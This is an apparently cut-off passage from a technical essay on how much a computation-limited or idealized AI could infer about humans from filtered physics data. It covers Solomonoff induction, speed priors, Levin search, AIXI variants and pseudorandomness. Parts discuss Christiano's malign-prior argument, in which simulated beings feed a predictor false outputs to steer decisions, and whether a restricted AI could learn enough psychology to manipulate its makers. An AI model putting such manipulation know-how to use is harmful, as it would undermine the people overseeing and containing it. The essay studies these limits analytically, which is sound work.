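In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky by arguing against a stronger claim than his. The stronger claim is that three frames would make Newtonian gravity one of the most likely theories, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly likely. Titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could produce the right equations without deducing anything, so what matters is whether the AI could use what it had learned.

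titotal grants that the first frames would teach an AI a great deal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the way its markings shift and disappear at the edges suggests a solid object in three dimensions, and a third frame can show acceleration. After that the returns shrink quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

A webcam cannot detect the attraction between two apples that Newton's law of gravitation predicts. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton, which in ten seconds would move each of them about a billionth of a metre. titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller, but correcting it does not change the conclusion. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s, but he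 needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a case to keep out the wind.

The camera shows two apples that accelerate downward at the same rate and do not approach each other. For a reasoner that has never heard of the Earth, titotal argues, this is evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. It is simpler to suppose that the ground pulls equally on everything, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship, than to suppose universal attraction, which requires an unseen object some $10^{25}$ times heavier than anything in view. General relativity is even harder to infer, because its predictions differ from Newton's by amounts that astronomers needed precise instruments to detect, such as an extra shift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. The bent grass does not help much, since its shape also depends on its stiffness, density and mass, which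 the picture does not show.

Finally, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, made by software that contains neither theory of gravity. A reasoner therefore cannot conclude from such images that their world must obey general relativity.

### Is general relativity simple, and what is in a frame?

A commenter on titotal's post pointed out that general relativity predicts almost the same force between everyday objects as Newton's law, so observing that force favours neither theory. The commenter argued that the choice then depends on the prior, and that Newton's theory may seem simpler only because of how people learn mathematics. titotal answered that Newton's law needs fewer symbols and fewer lines of code to simulate. The commenter objected that this confuses the length of a law with the work of computing its consequences.

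Solomonoff's prior does ignore running time, which supports the commenter. However, each hypothesis in the mixture has to be a program that outputs predictions, so general relativity takes more code than Einstein's one-line equation suggests. The program also has to define curved geometry and include a method for solving the equation, though a slow and crude one would do. General relativity's starting weight depends on how much longer its program is than the one for Newton's theory, which nobody in the exchange calculated. If it were 5 bits longer, general relativity would start with 1/32 of the weight of Newton's theory and would clearly be under consideration. With 100 extra bits, the fraction would be less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth.

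titotal later accepted that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the constant speed of light. The commenter, for their part, declined to defend the three-frame claim.

Several commenters thought that the light in a video frame would reveal more about those other laws than the apple's fall would. Shadows show that the light source is far away, water drops on the apple bend the light, and the lens separates colours slightly at the edges. titotal replied that a webcam records only three numbers at each point, each the total light passing through a coloured filter, and that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three totals. Another reader added that noise in an ordinary camera would hide the fine spectral lines from which physicists learned about atoms.

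One commenter proposed comparing the length of the theory with the size of the data as a more systematic test. They guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte, while an image holds a couple of megabytes. The image is therefore large enough to contain the evidence, but it may not do so, because nearly all of its data could describe the apple's skin and the noise in the sensor. In titotal's example, a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on provides no more information than one from a toy camera.

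For inferences about humans, the most important comment is that somebody made the picture, and titotal's trick leaves evidence of this even though it removes gravity from the data. Any adequate theory has to allow for an intelligent being who decided to produce the image and show it to the AI. This is also true of computer graphics, because the models of the apple and the grass had to be made too.

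### The limit on any inference

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, uses "maximum inference" to mean everything that follows from a set of data. Suppose a man tells you that he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence could guess the third sibling's sex with better than even odds, because nothing he said bears on it. The post also argues that real systems fall far short of the maximum, even where the data contain the answer, because extracting it takes too much computation.

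Occam's razor also limits how elaborate a theory the data can support. For any record of $n$ bits, a program slightly longer than $n$ bits can contain the record and print it. A theory that needs more bits than that program to reproduce the record has less weight than the program does. A short text therefore cannot give an ideal inducer good grounds for a detailed theory of its author, unless most of the detail follows from something simple.

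According to Yudkowsky, a reasoner cannot expect a new bit to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that each hypothesis makes a definite prediction and that those predicting a 1 have total weight $p$. Observing a 1 eliminates the others, which have weight $1-p$, and observing a 0 eliminates weight $p$. The expected weight eliminated is $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 1/2. A surprising bit can eliminate much more than half, but the reasoner expects such bits to be rare.

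The general version uses *entropy*, written $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a fact $F$ and data $D$,

$$I(F;D) = H(F) - H(F \mid D)$$

Here $H(F)$ is the reasoner's uncertainty about the fact before it sees the data, and $H(F \mid D)$ is its average uncertainty afterwards. The difference, $I(F;D)$, is the number of bits the data share with the fact, and is the probabilistic counterpart of algorithmic mutual information. On average, an ideal reasoner removes $I(F;D)$ bits of uncertainty, and no reasoner can remove more.

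Singling out one of 8 billion equally likely people takes about 33 bits, since $2^{33}$ is about 8.6 billion. A clue that provides 10 bits of information about the person's identity leaves about 8 million candidates. The total amount of data does not matter, since a terabyte of electron measurements may contain almost no information about who took them. Repetition does not help either because, as Yudkowsky notes, a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version.

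The limit protects a fact about people only if the data, combined with everything else the reasoner has, lack the bits needed to determine it. Thirty-three bits is very little compared with the information in a large technical corpus. An author's favourite phrases, choice of topics and spelling could easily supply that much to a reader who already had samples of everybody's writing.

### How the ideal would find humans in the data

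An ideal inducer can arrive at humans without any hypothesis that mentions them. One kind of program in its mixture simulates a universe and then reads the data off from some place inside it. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth quotes a breakdown of such a program's length by Wei Dai, which one can write as

$$K(P) + K(I \mid P) + K(A \mid P, I)$$

where $P$ is the laws of physics, $I$ is the starting conditions and $A$ is the address, the instructions for finding the data in the simulated universe and turning them into bits. If the data are a set of physics papers, then the same computation that produces the papers also produces the people who wrote them.

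*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) compares several programs that would predict what a certain person types next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another simulates the whole Earth, and another simulates the whole universe from the beginning. The last requires by far the most computation, but it may be the shortest program, because the universe probably started in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. Most of its code would specify how to find the person's typing within the simulated universe.

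A commenter on titotal's post reports an estimate by Yudkowsky that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits. The address that locates the data within the universe may well be longer. Choosing one star from $10^{22}$ takes about 73 bits, and the program still needs a planet, a time, a storage device and a rule for converting the device's physical state into text. If the laws involve chance, the program also has to specify how the chance events turned out or average over the possible histories. Nothing guarantees in advance that the address is short. It has to contain the information that picks out humans, just as directions to a book in the Library of Babel have to contain the information that picks out the book, and here the reasoner can get that information only from the data.

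Other programs compete with these. One commenter argued that AIXI, shown frames of a falling apple, would favor more complicated laws with a simpler rule for connecting them to the camera. With a corpus of papers, the main rival might be a program that captures the statistics of scientific prose and contains no stars or people. That program would probably have more weight at first. But if the physics program is 5,000 bits longer and the corpus is 10 billion bits long, the physics program makes up the difference by saving as little as one bit in every two million when encoding the corpus. If it has the right laws and address, no predictor does better on average, so an ideal inducer with enough data would come to rely on it.

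*Law without law* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from a much more radical starting point. It assumes only that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer sees next, and not that an external world exists. It then derives that the observer's experience will look as though there were an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. Both arguments are about the long run, and neither shows how much data about people an inducer needs before its hypotheses contain people like us.

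### Which facts about humans would technical data settle?

Suppose the data are physics and engineering papers, with no biographies, medicine or social science. These papers would determine some facts about people far more fully than others. Except where a source is named, the assignments below are inferred from the information limit, not measured.

An ideal reasoner could probably infer from such papers that makers exist, because the papers describe apparatus that someone built for a purpose. It could also infer the makers' units. If it knows the physics, it can work out the lengths of a metre and a second from a speed of light of 299,792,458 metres per second and a caesium clock frequency of 9,192,631,770 cycles per second. The makers' notation is on every page, including their habit of counting in tens. The reasoner could infer their engineering limits from the strongest magnet, the coldest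 sample and the smallest transistor that the papers report, and their rate of progress if the papers have dates.

The makers' bodies and senses are harder to infer, but technical data would narrow the possibilities. Engineers call light with wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres "visible", and they measure sound levels in air against a pressure of 20 micropascals, which is close to the faintest sound a person can hear. A filter that removed psychology would probably miss both facts. Typical laboratory temperatures, air pressure and the strength of gravity describe the planet's surface, and the dimensions of benches and hand tools give a rough body size. Counting in tens makes ten fingers more likely without proving it. Long author lists are evidence of cooperation, and so are experiments that no individual could have built, which would remain in the data if developers removed the lists.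 None of this would reveal whether people cooperate out of friendship, for pay or under orders.

It is hardest to say how much data an ideal reasoner would need to infer general human psychology. With unlimited computation, it could examine the simple universes and see what kinds of creatures write physics papers. Any trait that nearly all of them share takes few bits to infer. If nearly every such species craves approval, the reasoner would expect the same of humans before reading anything about them. If such species vary widely, it would need data about humans. The evolutionary psychologists in Yudkowsky's story rely on evolution being fairly predictable, but the story gives no evidence that it is. For a restricted AI, this may be the most important unknown, because manipulating people might require knowing only the traits common to most social species.

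Particular histories and customs, including names, religions, jokes and which gestures are rude, would remain undetermined. A commenter on titotal's post similarly argued that astronomers can use faint light to detect distant planets and estimate what stars are made of, but cannot locate the islands on those planets or learn what their inhabitants find beautiful. The commenter's reasons were that islands depend on chaotic details and that tastes are extremely complicated to simulate. Unlimited computation would remove the difficulty of simulating tastes, but not the uncertainty about which possible history took place.

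Suppose there are 1,000 independent yes-or-no facts about human customs, each equally likely to be true or false given everything that follows from physics. If the papers contain 30 bits of information about these facts, an ideal inducer still has 970 bits of uncertainty on average, and on most of the facts it can do little better than guess. How much it can learn depends on how well the developers filter the papers. A single stray page of acknowledgements, thanking a spouse and a funding agency, could settle several of these facts.

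### Other reasoners, and the reasoner itself

A program that simulates a universe may contain reasoning beings unrelated to humans. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that this makes the universal prior "malign". Beings in a simple universe could realize that programs simulating them carry weight in the prior, arrange for their universe to output accurate predictions of what a decision-maker elsewhere will observe, and then change the output at an important moment to get the decision they want. Xu estimates that specifying a universe with such beings might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes, compared with about a million bytes for the observations surrounding an important decision. If so, part of what an ideal inducer believed about humans would come from beings with an interest in misleading it. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist replies that no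 computer can calculate the universal prior, so beings in a computable universe cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate users of a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favour fast programs, and simulating a whole universe is extremely slow. A commenter answered that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation, since an expert adviser can guess how a government will weigh advice without simulating it. Wyeth does not find the argument obviously flawed, but lists many conditions it must meet and guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

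Wyeth traces the weakness that Christiano's argument exploits to the fact that Solomonoff induction does not assume it is running on a computer. Its hypotheses describe where the data come from, and its prior does not specially favor worlds that contain a predictor. The prior even allows for observations that come from inside a star. A real AI, however, is a physical object that somebody built, which is a substantial fact about its surroundings.

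AIXI's hypotheses are environments that receive its actions from outside. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces these with *universes*, each of which includes the agent and everything around it, so the agent has to predict its own actions as well as its observations. What it learns about itself then becomes evidence about the rest of the world, and vice versa.

The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy and its environment are always linked, in that they have positive mutual information. A universe whose agents resemble one another has a shorter description than one whose agents are all different, because the same code can describe several of them. The agent therefore expects others to behave somewhat as it would in their place. The resemblance may come from a common origin, as with two copies of one AI model, or from agents finding the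 same solution to the same problem.

An embedded AI can therefore learn about its makers from its own behaviour as well as from its code. Because they designed its mind, it can use its own goals, methods and mistakes as a first guess about how they think. People do something similar when they predict a stranger's behaviour by imagining themselves in the stranger's position. But the theorem shows only that the mutual information is greater than zero, so it could be small. For example, an AI that learned to reason from physics papers might check a derivation much as their authors would, but respond to praise very differently.

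## Can an algorithm approximate the ideal?

An ideal inducer can infer facts about people from physics by simulating universes until one reproduces its data. A real system needs a procedure that a computer can finish. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that any such procedure will miss some pattern that another computer program predicts perfectly. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction, but his proof applies to every predictor that a computer can run.

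### The diagonal argument

Sterkenburg reduces Putnam's proof to a few lines. Take any computable predictor $p$ and build a sequence against it, one bit at a time. Before writing each bit, run $p$ on the bits so far. If $p$ gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, write a 0, and otherwise write a 1:

$$x_{t+1}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p(1\mid x_1 \ldots x_t)>\tfrac12\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

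$p$ then gave every bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit at each step and at least $n$ bits over $n$ steps. Yet a program that contains $p$ and a few extra lines can print the sequence, and a predictor that used this program would lose nothing. The regret of $p$ therefore grows without bound. The argument assumes only that $p$ is computable, so no computable predictor learns every computable sequence.

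The missed pattern can be simple, as Laplace's rule of succession shows. After $n$ bits that include $k$ ones, the rule gives the next bit a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being a 1. For this rule, the construction produces the sequence 101010..., whose first six bits get probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, for a total loss of about 7.1 bits. Assigning probability 1/2 to every bit would lose only 6 bits. Adding "repeat 10" as a hypothesis fixes the rule for this sequence, but the new predictor is also computable, so a different sequence defeats it.

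*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to show that Solomonoff induction is not computable. If a computer could calculate Solomonoff's mixture $M$, it could also generate the sequence that defeats $M$. $M$ would give the first $t$ bits of that sequence a probability of at most $2^{-t}$, which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. But domination keeps this probability above a fixed positive number, the weight of the program that generates the sequence. These bounds contradict each other, so no computer can calculate $M$.

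In practice, the sequence that defeats a sophisticated predictor comes from a program that contains the whole predictor and takes longer to run than the predictor does. There is no obvious reason for such data to occur in nature, though a person with a copy of the predictor could produce it on purpose.

### An answer with no stopping point

A computer can still approximate $M(x)$. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The total never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$. But a short program may run for a trillion steps before it prints $x$, and no general method can tell in advance whether it will.

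Predicting is harder than computing $M(x)$, because a prediction compares two totals that are both still rising. Suppose that after a million steps the programs that continue the data with a 0 have a total weight of 3/1,024, and those that continue it with a 1 have a total weight of 1/1,024. The current prediction is a 75% chance of a 0. If an 8-bit program, which has a weight of 4/1,024, then prints the data followed by a 1, the chance of a 0 drops to 37.5%, and another slow program might raise it again.

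Leike and Hutter call a quantity of this kind *limit computable*. An algorithm can be stopped at any time to give a provisional answer, and its answers eventually converge on the correct value, but nobody knows how long that takes. An extra hour of computation can even make the answer worse. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out the theory of AIXI, describes the convergence as extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

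Sterkenburg argues that adding a sensible rule for when to stop does not solve the problem. If a computer can follow the rule, then the approximation and the rule together form a computable predictor, which fails by Putnam's argument. If no computer can follow the rule, nobody can use the method. Accepting limit-computable predictors as legitimate and looking for the best one among them does not help either, because a version of the diagonal argument applies at that level and at every higher level of uncomputability.

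Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything less computable. AIXI meets this requirement only if it is allowed to choose actions whose expected reward is within some small margin of the best. Some close variants of $M$ do not meet it. For example, one might want to exclude programs that print a few bits and then stop printing, since they predict nothing afterwards. For some reference machines, the remaining mixture is not limit computable.

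### Convergence or computability

Advocates of Solomonoff induction usually answer two complaints separately. Critics complain that the predictions depend on the reference machine, and advocates reply that predictions from different machines converge in the long run, with probability 1, if a computable environment generates the data. Critics also complain that no computer can run the method, and advocates reply that computers can run approximations. Sterkenburg relays critics' argument that these replies create a dilemma, because two computable approximations need not converge with each other.

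For example, suppose the repaired version of Laplace's rule starts with half its weight on the original rule and half on "repeat 10", and it and the original rule both see 20 alternating bits. Laplace's rule gave those bits a probability of about one in 3.9 million, so the repaired version is almost certain that the next bit will be a 1. Laplace's rule gives it a probability of exactly 1/2. More alternating bits will never make their predictions converge, because only the repaired version includes the hypothesis "repeat 10".

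Sterkenburg points out that any computable method, even one that seems as crude as Laplace's rule, counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some choice of reference machine and limits on computation. Requiring all acceptable approximations to share the same blind spots would restore convergence, but it would also rule out some computable patterns before seeing any data, which is the kind of assumption that Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. Someone might instead claim to hold the true Solomonoff probabilities and to use approximations only to report them, but it is doubtful that a brain or a computer can hold probabilities that it could never calculate.

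Ebtekar and colleagues agree that Solomonoff induction is not a practical algorithm, but they consider it the formal optimum for unlimited computation and believe there is evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate it. Sterkenburg's objection is a good reply to anyone who merely calls a system an approximation. It has less force when researchers measure how far a system's predictions are from those of a particular exact predictor on particular data, as they can with trained networks.

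The dilemma means that two very capable systems could read the same technical corpus, however long, and still disagree about the people who wrote it. Predicting what such a system would conclude requires knowing which hypotheses it can represent and in what order it tries them.

### Levin search

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) lists Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, among the main schemes for approximating Solomonoff's prior. Levin search solves inversion problems, which means that it takes a function $f$ and a value $y$ and looks for an input that $f$ turns into $y$. If $f$ is the reference machine and $y$ is the data, that input is a program that prints the data.

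The search tries every program but gives shorter ones more time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a schedule in which phase $i$ runs every program of length $\ell \le i$ for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. Phase 10, for example, gives each 1-bit program 512 steps and each 10-bit program one step. The next phase doubles the number of steps for each of these programs. The search therefore never gets stuck on a program that runs forever, and every program eventually gets all the steps it needs.

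A program of length $\ell$ gets a share of roughly $2^{-\ell}$ of the total time, so finding one that needs $t$ steps takes about

$$2^{\ell}\cdot t$$

steps. Apart from some overhead, this is the guarantee: if any program of length $\ell$ solves the problem, Levin search takes at most about $2^\ell$ times as long as that program, however large the problem is. For a 50-bit program that needs a million steps, the formula gives about $10^{21}$ steps. The overhead is not small, because each phase spends as much time on every other program length as on the right one. Adding up all the phases by the formula of Filan and colleagues gives about $1.6\times10^{23}$.

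A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would finish the search for the 50-bit program in about two days. 50 bits is only about six characters of ordinary text. For a 100-bit program with the same running time, the search would take about ten trillion years. For 1,000 bits, the factor $2^\ell$ alone is about $10^{301}$, and no conceivable computer could finish the search. If the laws of physics take about 500 bits, even they are far beyond the reach of this method.

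Noise makes the search even longer, because a program that reproduces a set of measurements exactly has to contain every random bit in them, and each of those bits doubles the search time. Finding a 30-bit law in data with 100 bits of noise would require a search for a 130-bit program.

However, these figures assume that the search finds the whole program at once. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver reuses its solutions to earlier problems. If a 1,000-bit theory consists of twenty 50-bit pieces, and the searcher can recognize each piece as progress when it finds it, then finding the whole theory takes only twenty times as much computation as finding one piece. Human science seems to work more like this, since Newton did not have to guess all of modern physics. The reduction depends entirely on being able to recognize partial progress, which cryptographers prevent by designing ciphers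 on which a nearly correct key works no better than any other wrong key.

### Priors that penalize slow programs

Levin search finds one program, while an inducer is supposed to average over many. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a *speed prior*, which reduces the weight of programs that take a long time to print the data. Filan and colleagues compare it with a simpler variant of their own. Up to a constant factor, the two priors are

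$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

The sums run over programs $p$ that print $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps $p$ takes to do so. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is Schmidhuber's prior. In the variant, $S_{Kt}$, doubling a program's running time reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length.

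Suppose two programs print the same data. One has 30 bits and takes $2^{40}$ steps (about a trillion), while the other has 50 bits and takes $2^{10}$ steps (about a thousand).

| Prior | Weight of the short, slow program | Weight of the long, fast program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | $2^{-30}$ | $2^{-50}$ | about a million to 1 for the slow one |
| $S_{Kt}$ | $2^{-70}$ | $2^{-60}$ | about a thousand to 1 for the fast one |
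| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $2^{-100}$ | $2^{-110}$ | about a thousand to 1 for the slow one |

Schmidhuber's prior gives the same ranking as Solomonoff's in this case because it also doubles the penalty for length. Two reasonable ways of penalizing computation time can thus reverse the ranking of two explanations that fit the data equally well.

A speed prior barely affects the hypotheses that simulate a whole universe, because its penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Under $S_{Kt}$, a program that needed $10^{120}$ steps would lose only about 400 bits. In the earlier example of a 10-billion-bit corpus, where the physics program started 5,000 bits behind its rival, another 400 bits would make little difference. nostalgebraist's argument that practical approximations favour fast programs is therefore weak if it refers to the weights in $S_{Kt}$, but much stronger for a reasoner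 that has to run the programs itself.

The guarantee for $S_{Kt}$ is nearly as good as Solomonoff's, provided that a fast program generates the data. By domination, if a program $p$ prints the data with certainty, the total log loss is at most

$$\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p,x)$$

If a 1,000-bit program takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, the loss on the first million bits is at most about 1,040 bits, compared with at most 1,000 for Solomonoff induction. The difference between the two bounds keeps growing with the data, but very slowly.

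Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for environments that involve chance, as long as a program can estimate their probabilities, to within a constant factor, in *polynomial time*. This means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data. Suppose each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and let $L$ be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ expects to lose at most

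$$2D+2\sqrt{L\,D}$$

more than that, where $D$ grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If $D$ were 20 and the informed predictor expected 10,000 mistakes, the other would expect at most about 930 more. Filan and colleagues prove a similar result for Schmidhuber's prior only when the data involve no chance, and suspect that it fails otherwise. This matters for human behaviour, which nobody expects to predict without error.

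Unlike $M$, both priors are computable, but computing them takes an enormous amount of time. Filan and colleagues' algorithm for Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time, so each additional bit of data can multiply the work by a constant. Their algorithm for $S_{Kt}$ takes doubly exponential time, which means the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Better programming cannot make either computation run in polynomial time, because Putnam's argument applies again. If a computer could calculate a speed prior in polynomial time, it could also generate in polynomial time a sequence whose every bit the prior would predict incorrectly. This would contradict the guarantee that the prior learns, with few mistakes, every sequence that can be generated in polynomial time.

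For sequences that a fast program generates, computing Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time, but the constant contains a factor of $2^{2\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits. For a 50-bit program, this factor is about $10^{30}$, which makes the computation impractical.

Filan and colleagues contrast these priors with an older method by Vladimir Vovk, which does run in polynomial time. The user must limit the complexity and running time of the hypotheses in advance, and the method guarantees nothing about patterns that exceed those limits.

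### AIXItl and its self-rating programs

The natural goal for an agent that acts is to do at least as well as any program of at most $\ell$ bits that takes at most $t$ steps per action. Hutter's AIXItl achieves a version of this. An agent that kept AIXI's formula but restricted its hypotheses to short, fast environments would still have to search every possible future, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* dismisses this approach as practically useless. In chess, such an agent would only match players that search by brute force within the time limit, and these play very badly.

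AIXItl instead searches through policies. It runs every program of at most $\ell$ bits, and each one proposes an action together with a rating, which is its estimate of the future reward it would earn. AIXItl then takes the action with the highest rating. This would fail immediately if programs could exaggerate, since the most boastful would always win. AIXItl therefore accepts only programs that come with a proof that they never overrate themselves. It works as follows:

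1. Before acting, it goes through all strings up to a chosen length, $\ell_P$, and checks which are valid proofs that some program never claims more than the reward expected under AIXI's universal mixture.
2. It keeps the programs with such proofs and discards those longer than $\ell$ bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs the remaining programs on the history so far. A program that has not answered after $t$ steps gets a rating of zero for that cycle.
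4. It carries out the action with the highest rating, observes what happens and starts the next cycle.

The agent can follow a different program in every cycle. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the preparation takes on the order of $\ell_P^2\cdot 2^{\ell_P}$ steps, and each action takes on the order of $2^{\ell}\cdot t$. If $\ell$ is 50 bits and $t$ is a million steps, a single action takes about $10^{21}$ steps. A one-megabyte program, small by modern standards, has about 8 million bits, which makes $2^{\ell}$ a number with about 2.4 million digits.

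The guarantee is also narrow, because it compares programs' provable ratings rather than their actual success. Suppose a program manages people superbly, using rules of thumb that nobody can analyse. It can always satisfy the proof requirement by rating itself at zero, but AIXItl would then choose any less capable program with a modest, provable claim over it. Skill with people may well be unprovable in this way. AIXItl could benefit from such a program only if a short enough proof established how much reward to expect from it.

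### A smaller set of hypotheses

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) instead built an agent that ran on the computers of the time. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, they presented it as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, after the two methods that replace the uncomputable parts of AIXI's formula.

*Monte Carlo tree search* replaces the exhaustive planning. The agent samples possible futures from its model, estimates how much reward each action leads to, and takes more samples for the actions that look promising. *Context tree weighting* replaces the mixture over all programs. A context tree is a small table that gives a probability for the next bit based on the last few bits. For example, one tree might give a 1 a probability of 0.9 after a 0, and 0.5 after a 1. Deeper trees use more of the preceding bits. There are 458,330 trees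 that use at most the last five bits, and each additional bit roughly squares that number. The method can still average over all of them exactly because they share most of their branches. It gives smaller trees more weight.

The time needed to process each new observation is proportional to the depth of the trees and does not grow with the history, so Veness and colleagues consider it reasonable to run the agent for millions of cycles. Its estimates of future reward provably converge if the environment follows fixed probabilities that depend only on a limited stretch of recent history and the trees are deep enough to cover that stretch. For the agent's actions to approach the best possible ones, the environment must also allow recovery from every mistake. Veness and colleagues admit that their argument for this last result is not completely rigorous.

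Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems: two mazes, a four-by-four grid, two versions of a puzzle about a tiger, noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors, a three-card form of poker, and a version of Pacman in which the player sees only part of the maze. The agent had to discover the rules of each by trial and error. In the tiger puzzle, one door hides gold worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. Listening uses up 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the indicated door after listening once has an expected value of −6.5 points, so it is better to listen again. If the second answer agrees with the first, the expected value rises to about 6.7. Veness and colleagues describe their results across the nine problems as encouraging, and their work showed that AIXI's formula could lead to a working program.

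Rock-paper-scissors comes closest to psychology. The agent's opponent always plays rock again after winning a round with rock, and otherwise plays at random. A context tree can represent this habit because the habit depends only on the previous round. To represent an opponent who holds a grudge about something that happened a thousand rounds ago, the tree would have to reach back that far and learn separate probabilities for a vast number of histories. The agent is fast because it leaves out hypotheses of this kind.

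### Which loss matters for human psychology?

Each of these methods lacks universality, speed or reliability, but some of these shortcomings matter more than others for what an AI could work out about people.

Giving up full universality probably matters least, because human behaviour is not designed to defeat a particular predictor. Human brains also respond in real time with limited physical resources, so some reasonably fast program can presumably predict people about as well as any program can. If so, a time-limited guarantee like that of $S_{Kt}$ would cover human behaviour.

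The search's running time is a much greater obstacle. A program for human psychology could simulate the universe and find people in it. Such a program might be fairly short but need an astronomical number of steps. Alternatively, it could describe human minds directly, which would be much faster to run but would take far more than 50 bits. Levin search takes about $2^\ell\cdot t$ steps, which is prohibitive in both cases because $t$ is huge in the first and $2^\ell$ is huge in the second. An ideal inducer can use the first kind of program, but a system with limited computation cannot, even if it has the same data.

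Shrinking the set of hypotheses makes the search feasible, but it may exclude exactly the hypotheses about minds. The remaining option is to search in stages, where each partial theory improves the predictions enough to be worth keeping. A restricted AI would have unusually little to guide such a search. Suppose that only 300 bits of its corpus depend on facts about people, and that each new piece of a theory of people takes 50 bits to state. A piece is worth adding only if it shortens the encoding of the corpus by at least 50 bits, so the corpus could support at most six pieces.

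A limited reasoner might also skip the search and think about evolution in general terms, as biologists do, without simulating any particular planet. It could ask what kinds of animals build laboratories and what such animals would need from one another. The theorems about Levin search and speed priors neither show that this would work nor rule it out.

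## What stays hidden when computation is limited?

A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, and the product determines the two primes. Yet nobody has published a way to recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and much of modern cryptography depends on this. An ideal inducer could find them by trying every pair, but a reasoner with limited computation may be unable to find an answer even when its data determine it.

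### A million bits from a short seed

A *pseudorandom generator* is a short, fast program that stretches a random string, called the *seed*, into a much longer string that no feasible test can tell from coin flips. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives the example of JAX, a software library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

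Suppose a generator is 2,000 bits long and turns a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. An ideal inducer predicting these bits one at a time at first favours the fair coin, whose program is far shorter, but also gives some weight to the generator with each of the $2^{128}$ possible seeds. The first 128 or so bits rule out nearly every seed but the right one. The generator with that seed predicts every later bit with certainty, while the coin gives each one a probability of one half, so the generator overtakes the coin after about 2,000 more bits. The inducer's total log loss is about 2,128 bits, the combined length of the generator and seed, and it predicts the remaining 998,000 or so bits almost perfectly.

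A predictor with limited computation never reaches that point. If no fast test can tell the output from coin flips, no fast predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Such a predictor therefore loses about one bit for each bit of output, or about a million bits in total. Trying all the seeds at $10^{18}$ per second would take about 11 trillion years.

Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that, for any secure generator with $n$ bits of output, the best fast predictor has an expected loss of at least $n-2$ bits, minus a correction that becomes negligible as the seed gets longer. The theorem describes the trend as seeds grow, so applying it to a 128-bit seed assumes that the particular generator is as strong as cryptographers think.

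### One-way functions

Secure generators exist only if *one-way functions* do. A one-way function $f$ is fast to compute but hard to invert. More exactly, for every fast algorithm $A$ and a random input $x$ of $n$ bits,

$$\Pr\big[A(f(x)) \text{ is an input that } f \text{ sends to } f(x)\big] < \text{negl}(n)$$

where $\text{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of $n$. "Fast" means polynomial time, as before. The definition requires inversion to be hard for almost all inputs, since a lock that opened for half of all wrong keys would be useless. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. Nobody has proved that any one-way function exists, and a proof would also settle the famous question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

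The generator's output does have a short description that runs quickly. *Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* makes this precise:

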